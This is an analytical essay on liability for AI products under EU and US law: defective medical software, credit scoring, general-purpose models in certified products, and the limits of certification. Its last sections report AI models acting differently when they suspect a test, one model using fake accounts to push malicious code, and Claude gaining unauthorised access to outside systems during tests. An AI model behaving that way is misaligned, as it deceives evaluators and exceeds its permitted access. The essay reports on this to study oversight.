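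Information does not count as a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a product liability claim over a harmful health tip in an Austrian newspaper for that reason. The manufacturer might likewise argue that a wrong scan result is only wrong information. The argument is weaker here, because the patient's complaint is about the software that produced the result.

The Directive also covers some products that certification does not cover. A hospital that builds a program for its own patients can avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's high-risk rules. But the Directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so the hospital could be liable for harm the program causes even if it was not at fault.

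A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Missing one tumour does not prove that a tumour-detection program is defective. If the program finds 92 of every 100 tumours and its maker is open about that, nobody is entitled to expect it to find all of them. A patient has a better case if the program has a particular weakness, such as finding only 60 per cent of small tumours close to the heart when a sound program would find 90 per cent.

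The court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the program's foreseeable use, whether it can keep learning, and the relevant safety requirements. It can therefore take account of what a notified body checked. A recall also counts, but does not alone create a presumption that the product is defective. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. The manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the radiologist was tired. Even if the radiologist was negligent, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from the hospital.

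### Breach of safety rules and the burden of proof

The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but most of the evidence about the program is in the manufacturer's hands. Several rules make her task easier:

- If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
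- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the program breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction has the same effect, for example if the program attaches another patient's report to her scan.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
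- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The second rule is the main link between certification law and compensation. If the law requires the program to record its operations and it cannot, the court must presume a defect, an example given in Recital 46. A failure to register the system in the EU database would not help the patient's claim, because registration does not prevent missed tumours.

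The last rule matters because statistics about a program cannot show for certain why it missed a particular tumour. Out of 100 patients with small tumours near the heart, the defective program misses 40 and a sound one would miss 10. If the sound program finds every tumour the defective one finds, the defect explains 30 of the 40 misses, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it explains this patient's. A German court normally has to be convinced of a fact, and 75 per cent may not be enough. It should be enough if the patient only has to show that the link is likely, although the Directive does not define "likely" as a percentage.

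She does not have to explain how the neural network works, or even show that proving her case is difficult. But the manufacturer can rebut every presumption, for instance by running her scan through a non-defective program and showing that it misses the tumour too. She may also have to show that treatment eight months earlier would have helped. French courts can compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, while German courts generally do not.

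### Why compliance is only a partial defence

A certificate gives the manufacturer only limited protection, because a program is legally defective if it lacks either the safety the law requires or the safety the public is entitled to expect. If the manufacturer proves that it met every legal requirement, the patient loses the presumption of a defect that a breach would create, but she can still argue that the program was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

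This is reasonable, given how little a certificate may show. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a notified body that samples files may never have read this program's file. But a careful assessment should carry weight. If the notified body examined the results for tumours near the heart and had good reasons to accept them, the patient will find it harder to convince a court that the public could expect more.

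Complying with a legal requirement is a full defence only when doing so caused the defect. This might happen if the law required hospitals to store scans in a compressed format that hid small tumours, and the program had to read that format. Such cases will be rare, because most requirements specify a result and leave the design to the manufacturer.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence is unlikely to succeed if an ordinary test on small tumours would have revealed the weakness, but it is more plausible if no known test could have found it. States may exclude the defence, and Finland's bill does so while Germany keeps it, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

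Notified bodies are not among the companies liable under the Directive, so a patient who wants to sue one has to do so under national law, as the women with PIP implants did. If the manufacturer is insolvent, states may compensate victims through a special scheme, but they do not have to.

### Postponed AI rules and late national laws

The patient's position would be weaker if the manufacturer had put the program on the market in March 2027. The Product Liability Directive would cover it, but the AI Act's requirements for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028. A missing log or unexamined training data would therefore not breach the Act or create a presumption of defect on that basis. The period between the two start dates was almost eight months on the original timetable and is now almost 20.

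The effect will last much longer for designs already on the market before August 2028, which stay exempt until they change significantly. A patient injured in 2033 could therefore be suing over a program that never had to meet the AI requirements.

She would still have other ways to prove a defect. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires reliable clinical data, so if the manufacturer never tested the program on small tumours near the heart, she could argue that it breached that law. The rules on disclosure and technical complexity also apply in full. She might cite the postponed requirements as evidence of what the public could expect, since legislators published them in 2024. The manufacturer would answer that legislators postponed them because the standards were not ready, and a court could reasonably side with either.

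The loss of logs may matter most, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it has and to organise it in a new document, but cannot recover a record that the program never made. Without the logging duty, the patient may lose both the evidence and the presumption that would have made up for its absence.

Her rights also depend on where she lives, because member states have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As of 5 December, Austria seemed almost certain to miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Germany published its new law on 27 October.

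Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed all 27 member states in August. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and twelve others, including Germany, had drafts. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some of these states may have caught up since, but several will probably be late.

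In a state that is late in putting the Directive into national law, a patient would generally have to rely on the old law, under which the manufacturer could dispute whether software is a product. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Either route would add a legal dispute to a case that is already hard to prove.

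### Why the borrower needs other laws

Under the Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal files. The borrower has lost only money. According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive, but claims under other laws are unaffected.

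Excluding financial loss from no-fault liability has a practical purpose. One faulty credit-scoring model could cost 100,000 borrowers 900 euros each, a total of 90 million euros, and an insurer would struggle to price that risk. But the borrowers still lose the money, and few people will go to court over 900 euros. The exclusion also affects people who let AI agents manage their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers who give an agent their login details that they would bear any losses themselves.

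| | Patient with a missed tumour | Borrower with a faulty score |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Product Liability Directive | GDPR, discrimination law or other national law |
| Who pays | The manufacturer, whether or not it was at fault | Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data, unless it proves it was not responsible for the harm |
| Help with proof | Disclosure orders and presumptions | The right to an explanation of the score |
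| Value of the CE marking to the defendant | Some evidence that the product was safe | Very little |

Article 82 of the GDPR is the borrower's best option. It entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. The agency probably breached the requirement that personal data be accurate by using someone else's bill. However, the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a claimant must also prove that the breach caused them damage, however minor.

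If she would have scored 63 without the bill, she would probably have got the loan, and she can claim the 900 euros. If she would have scored 58, the bank would have refused her anyway, so the error cost her no money, although she might still claim for distress. She can ask for these figures under her right to an explanation, which partly makes up for not having the disclosure rules that the patient can use.

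Her claim is harder if the data are correct and the model is poor. A forecast is not inaccurate just because she would have repaid the loan. She could argue that the score was an unlawful automated decision, but she would then have to show that a lawful decision would have been in her favour. Article 82 also applies only to organisations that process personal data or decide how others process it. If the bank had bought the software and run it itself, the developer might never have handled her data and could fall outside the GDPR.

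EU discrimination law applies if a bank's lending model disadvantages an ethnic group. Once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove there was none. EU law has no equivalent general rule for age, disability or religion in lending, so protection on those grounds depends on the country. Ordinary liability law also varies. In France, people can get compensation for purely financial loss caused by another's fault, while in Germany they often need a contract or the breach of a law meant to protect them. It is uncertain whether the AI Act's requirements would count as such a law, and for credit scoring they do not apply before 2 December 2027.

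### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under national fault rules, victims have to identify a wrongful act or omission and prove that it caused their loss. According to Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*, the Commission thought AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity could make this very difficult.

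The proposal would have allowed courts to order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Its presumption of causation would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. Suppose the scoring agency had failed to examine its training data for bias, and newcomers to the country scored too low. A newcomer would have had to prove that failure and show that the score led to the refusal. If the failure was reasonably likely to have affected the score, the court would have presumed that it did.

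The proposal would not, however, have created a new right to compensation for lost money. A borrower with no basis for a claim under German law would still have had none. Borrowers like her therefore lost only help with proving a claim when the proposal was withdrawn, and that help matters most when national law already recognises their loss.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so on 6 October 2025. As a result, the EU has no general civil liability regime specific to AI (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided on 3 December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

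The dispute returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the Council, where national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

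Kokalari's argument does not address Benifei's point about compensation, and the high-risk part of the AI Act is not yet in force. But some supporters of new rules also overlook existing law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger does not. If AI software injures someone, its maker will soon be liable under the same Directive as the charger's maker. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, whether a charger or AI software causes it.

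Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI, where the gap is clearer. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during the summer. The Product Liability Directive compensates people, not companies, and applies only to products put on the market or into service.

The political divisions may be shifting. In February 2025 the liberal Renew group joined the centre-right in opposing the proposal in a committee opinion, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 10 November 2026 Renew held a seminar on chatbots that harm children, with the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) says the Commission promised to assess whether a new proposal is needed, and suggests that the assessment should consider how easily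 families can seek redress. For newly marketed software, the Product Liability Directive lets such families claim for death or medically recognised psychological injury and gives them access to the company's evidence. They would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm.

### When American approval blocks a claim

In the United States, the regulatory route a medical device takes can determine whether an injured patient may sue. Federal device law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. A court that orders a manufacturer to pay damages for a dangerous design in effect requires a different design. The Supreme Court has therefore had to decide when FDA review creates a federal requirement that such a judgment would contradict.

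In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) route. It failed three years after her operation, and she needed emergency surgery. The justices unanimously allowed her design claim to proceed, and a majority of five also allowed her manufacturing and labelling claims. The Court reasoned that 510(k) review checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one and does not set a safety standard for its design. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

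In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The justices ruled eight to one that approval imposed federal requirements, because the manufacturer could not change the approved design in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The ruling barred Riegel's claims that the design and label should have been different. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

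In the US, a breach of safety rules is therefore almost the only basis for suing the maker of a fully approved device, while in the EU it is one of several ways to prove a defect. But *Riegel* protects few AI devices, because nearly all have only 510(k) clearance, so an American patient could probably sue over a misread scan. The manufacturer might not be allowed to tell the jury about the clearance. In a 2016 surgical mesh case, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude such evidence because it had little bearing on safety.

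### Whether approval should limit liability

Supporters of the American rule argue that it makes liability predictable. A manufacturer can design one product to satisfy the FDA without guessing what juries in 50 states will think of it. If liability is too uncertain, manufacturers may withdraw useful devices or never develop them.

They also trust the FDA to weigh benefits that a jury may overlook. An approved program might find 100 tumours a year that doctors would have missed, while its false all-clears cause doctors to miss five they would have found. Each jury sees one of those five patients and none of the 100 the program helped. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument for the majority in *Riegel*. It is a good reason for courts to respect a decision by experts who considered the same risk and accepted it for a larger benefit.

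Expert review is a weaker reason to block claims about risks the experts did not know of. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in October 2007 because some had fractured. The FDA had approved them as a change to an existing device, without a new clinical trial. Many patients sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims, relying on *Riegel*. Medtronic agreed to a settlement the same month, so some patients received money, but they could not count on winning it in court.

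Protection from lawsuits also weakens the incentive to fix a problem after approval. If a flaw will injure ten more patients at an average cost of 150,000 euros each, a manufacturer that must compensate them all saves money by spending a million euros on a repair. If the law bars their claims, the manufacturer saves money by doing nothing, unless a regulator intervenes or its reputation suffers. The same is true if only five of the ten can prove their case, because compensation then costs 750,000 euros. A right to sue therefore has little effect on safety if claimants cannot get the evidence.

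Lawsuits can also produce evidence that regulators lack. Courts can make a company hand over internal test results and emails, but if a judge dismisses the case at the start, nobody outside the company may ever read them. Defenders of *Riegel* can answer that lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to learn about a fault, and that many settlements are confidential. Those are reasons to improve incident reporting, but a patient may still need the documents to prove a claim.

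A compromise would protect manufacturers from claims only if the regulator had examined the risk with complete information. Courts would then have to decide what the regulator knew, which would make the protection less predictable. In 2001 the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims that a company had deceived the FDA, partly because it considered policing such fraud the agency's job.

The case for protecting manufacturers is even weaker under the AI Act. The providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, so courts have no expert decision to defer to. A notified body's approval deserves more weight, but only for the parts of a product it examined. If no assessor has read a manufacturer's file, the manufacturer should not be able to use the certificate to defeat an injured patient's claim.

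## General-purpose models inside certified products

Many AI products now run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company built and supplies to thousands of businesses. A notified body can read the product manufacturer's entire file and still learn little about this model, the most important part of the product. The model maker may also replace the model every few months, including long after the notified body has issued its certificate.

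Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage program in 2029. Patients who arrive at the emergency department type in their symptoms, and the program flags those who need a doctor at once. The program is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, so it is also a high-risk AI system. The company did not train its own language model, so the program sends each patient's text to a model on another company's servers and converts the reply into an urgency level.

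### Who must prove what

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All their makers have duties under Article 53, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most capable models also have duties under Article 55, because these models carry "systemic risk", meaning they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

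| Company | What it must do | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model for authorities, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | In addition, test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
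| Triage company | Show that the finished program meets all the Section 2 requirements, run a quality management system and monitor the program after sale | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program and monitor its use | 2 August 2028 |

The model maker does not have to show that its model is good enough for triage. It must describe the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, but the minimum information listed in Annex XII is mostly basic facts, such as input formats, licence terms and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include error rates for particular groups of people.

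The triage company must therefore prove things about a model it cannot inspect. Article 10 requires suitable training data, for example, but the company has never seen the text on which the other company trained the model. It can only test how the model behaves. The notified body has the same problem, because the triage company cannot give it access to a trained model that another company holds. (For cybersecurity, the deeming rule in the Cyber Resilience Act may help, but there is no such rule for accuracy or bias.)

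The Commission's AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the triage program. If the national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

### What the two companies must share

Article 25(4) is meant to solve the triage company's problem. The European Union's 2026 amendment reworded it to require the two companies to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the triage company needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give their models away. Covering makers of free models may achieve little, because a company that downloads a free model may never have contact with its maker.

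The amendment also introduced fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. But Article 25(4) does not specify how much notice the model maker must give before an update. A good agreement for the triage company would guarantee 60 days' notice, keep the old version available during that time and let the company test the new one. A small company may struggle to get such terms from a supplier with thousands of customers.

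The agreement should also cover experiments. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes how developers send randomly chosen users to a version still being tested. If the model maker did this with the triage company's traffic, some patients would get an urgency level from a model that nobody had tested for triage.

Article 25(2) deals with a different case, in which a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. By changing the system's purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but must help the new provider by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing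 known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company that sells a writing assistant and never wanted anyone to use it to select job applicants. However, any supplier can add such a ban to its terms. The new provider would still have to prove that its tool meets every requirement, but would have no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to do so.

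The exception appears only in Article 25(2), so the triage company's supplier apparently cannot use it to avoid a written agreement under Article 25(4). The boundary between the two provisions is uncertain because Article 25(4) also covers suppliers of complete AI systems. The company with the recruiting tool could argue that the chat system is now a component of its product, so the supplier must enter into a written agreement with it. The supplier could reply that this would make the exception pointless. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

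Some employers may become providers without realising it. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which the personnel department then uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the system high-risk and the employer its provider. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Its series of papers received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells such assistants, but the concern is reasonable. An employer that became a provider would need a conformity assessment for software it did not design, possibly without help from the company that did.

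### When an update requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same hospital keeps using the system. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Section 2 requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to the Commission's general guide to product law, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, so a new assessment can cost much less than the first.

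Article 43(4) also exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider has described the changes in its technical documentation. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024) describes this learning as automatic adaptation. The exemption resembles the change plans that the FDA authorises.

A language model that its maker replaces every few months fits this exemption poorly, because the triage program does not learn. The triage company would do better to rely on the definition itself and argue that it planned for replacements in the initial assessment. The plan's precision then matters, because a statement such as "We may install newer versions of the model" gives a notified body almost nothing to assess.

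### An update that makes triage worse for one group

Before the next update, the triage company runs the old and new models on 2,000 past cases in which the patient needed a doctor at once. In 200 of them, the patient wrote in a second language.

| Patients | Urgent cases | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 1,800 | 144 (8%) | 108 (6%) |
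| Writing in a second language | 200 | 16 (8%) | 32 (16%) |
| All | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 140 (7%) |

The new model misses fewer urgent cases overall but twice as many among patients writing in a second language. If the company looks only at the bottom row, it will install the update and consider it an improvement.

The triage company has the main duty to notice the problem, because it must keep the program accurate and check it for bias. The model maker has no duty to test its model on triage cases, but if it knows that the new version performs poorly on text with imperfect grammar, it should say so in the information it gives customers.

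The hospital must also monitor the program, but it sees too few cases to detect the change quickly. If 20 urgent patients write in a second language over three months, the update raises the expected number of misses from 1.6 to 3.2. The hospital would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing two misses or fewer, which would look normal. By the time it has enough cases to be sure, the model maker may have replaced the model again.

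Whether the update requires a new assessment depends largely on what the triage company wrote in its original file:

- If the plan allows a new model only when it misses at most 10 per cent of urgent cases in each language group, this update fails. The company must keep the old version or fix the problem, perhaps by translating the text first. Installing the update anyway would be a substantial modification.
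- If the plan sets a limit of 10 per cent only for all patients together, the update passes. The company can argue that it planned the change. The better view is that nobody assessed a doubling of the error rate in one group, so the plan does not cover it.
- If there is no plan, the update is probably a substantial modification, because it affects the program's compliance with the rules on accuracy and bias.

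Under the second plan, an authority could still order the company to correct the program, since the requirements apply whether or not a new assessment is due. But the certificate would remain valid until someone noticed the problem. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vague plan saves the triage company money later, so the notified body should insist on limits for each group. Device law may also require the notified body to approve the change, whatever the AI Act allows.

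Responsibility is less clear if the model maker installs the update without telling anyone. Under Article 25(1), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A literal reading could make the model maker responsible for the whole triage program and release the company that sold it. A court would probably resist that result, because the model maker changed its own model and the triage company chose to depend on it. The question is much less likely to arise if the triage company has negotiated a fixed version or a notice period.

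An update to one product can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second program sets its alarms partly by the first one's risk score. The first program's provider updates it within an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, so no new assessment is due, and the hospital may be the only organisation that knows the two are connected.

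### What a signature on the Code of Practice means

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary and explains how model makers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. They may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard as of October 2026.

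Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Code gives a signatory a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can decide that the company has done too little without first rebutting a presumption. Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms this and describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", which legislators gave as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve them through a binding act.

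A buyer could easily miss the difference. Suppose the triage company states in its brochure that the program uses a model whose maker has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that the Commission has found the Code adequate. Both statements may be true, but the Commission's finding concerns the text of the Code and does not show that any particular company follows it. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, which makes the mistake more likely.

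A signatory could keep every promise in the Code and still show little about how well its model handles triage. The Code's safety chapter concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of that chapter requires the company to assign four kinds of responsibility for such risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A hospital may reasonably prefer a supplier with these sensible arrangements, but they would not show that the model misses 16 per cent of urgent cases among patients writing in a second language.

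### How much tests before release can show

Model makers test for the dangers in the Code before they release a model, and outsiders have begun to examine how much those tests prove. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one of the most detailed accounts of such work, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophe, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

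METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

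Jurkovic and colleagues based their conclusion on a fairly brief review that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, that assurance weakens each time the product switches to a more capable version. A certificate issued in January that relies on the model maker's safety tests may have little support by December, even if the maker tested honestly and found nothing wrong.

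Tests are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Evaluators found in 2026 that recent models often suspect this, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The effect is hard to separate from real improvement. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into accepting malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or suspicion of a test.

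Tests can provide less evidence about a model if it recognises them. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if it recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the evaluators may not know which 100 those were. With 100 tests, the limit rises to about 3 per cent.

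This problem matters less for ordinary products. The triage program misses some patients because the model misreads their sentences, and the model will probably misread them whether or not it suspects a test. The 2,000 past cases remain good evidence about errors of this kind. Suspicion matters more for conduct that a model could choose to hide, such as sabotage or deception. A model that also suspects a test during real use might behave well there, but a hospital would be unwise to depend on that.

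### What monitoring and embedded assessors add

Supporters of these certificates can reply that nobody should expect a single test to cover a product that keeps changing. Providers can monitor the product in use, report incidents and let outsiders examine their work repeatedly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) takes a similar view of model makers. For misalignment, it calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessment of one model at its public release.

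Incident reporting is already mandatory for makers of medical devices and of models with systemic risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* by 春夏冬 (2026).

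Outside scrutiny has already helped to uncover a failure. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Monitoring worked in the end, but the first search would have left the false impression that there were only three incidents if nobody had needed the records for another purpose.

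Evaluators with closer access can also reach a more precise conclusion than "low risk". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which a pass-or-fail certificate would not show.

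The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than silence, but a hospital still has to trust METR's judgement much as it has to trust a notified body's. The evaluators had also seen examples, withheld from the public version of the risk report, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

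These assessors examine the model maker for catastrophic risks. None of them tests whether the triage program treats patients equally, so that testing is left to the triage company and its notified body. Running 2,000 stored cases through each new version would take little time and would reveal the doubled error rate before it affected any patient. The AI Act will require a monitoring plan for the program, and the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for such plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to repeat their tests for each group whenever a supplier changes the model.
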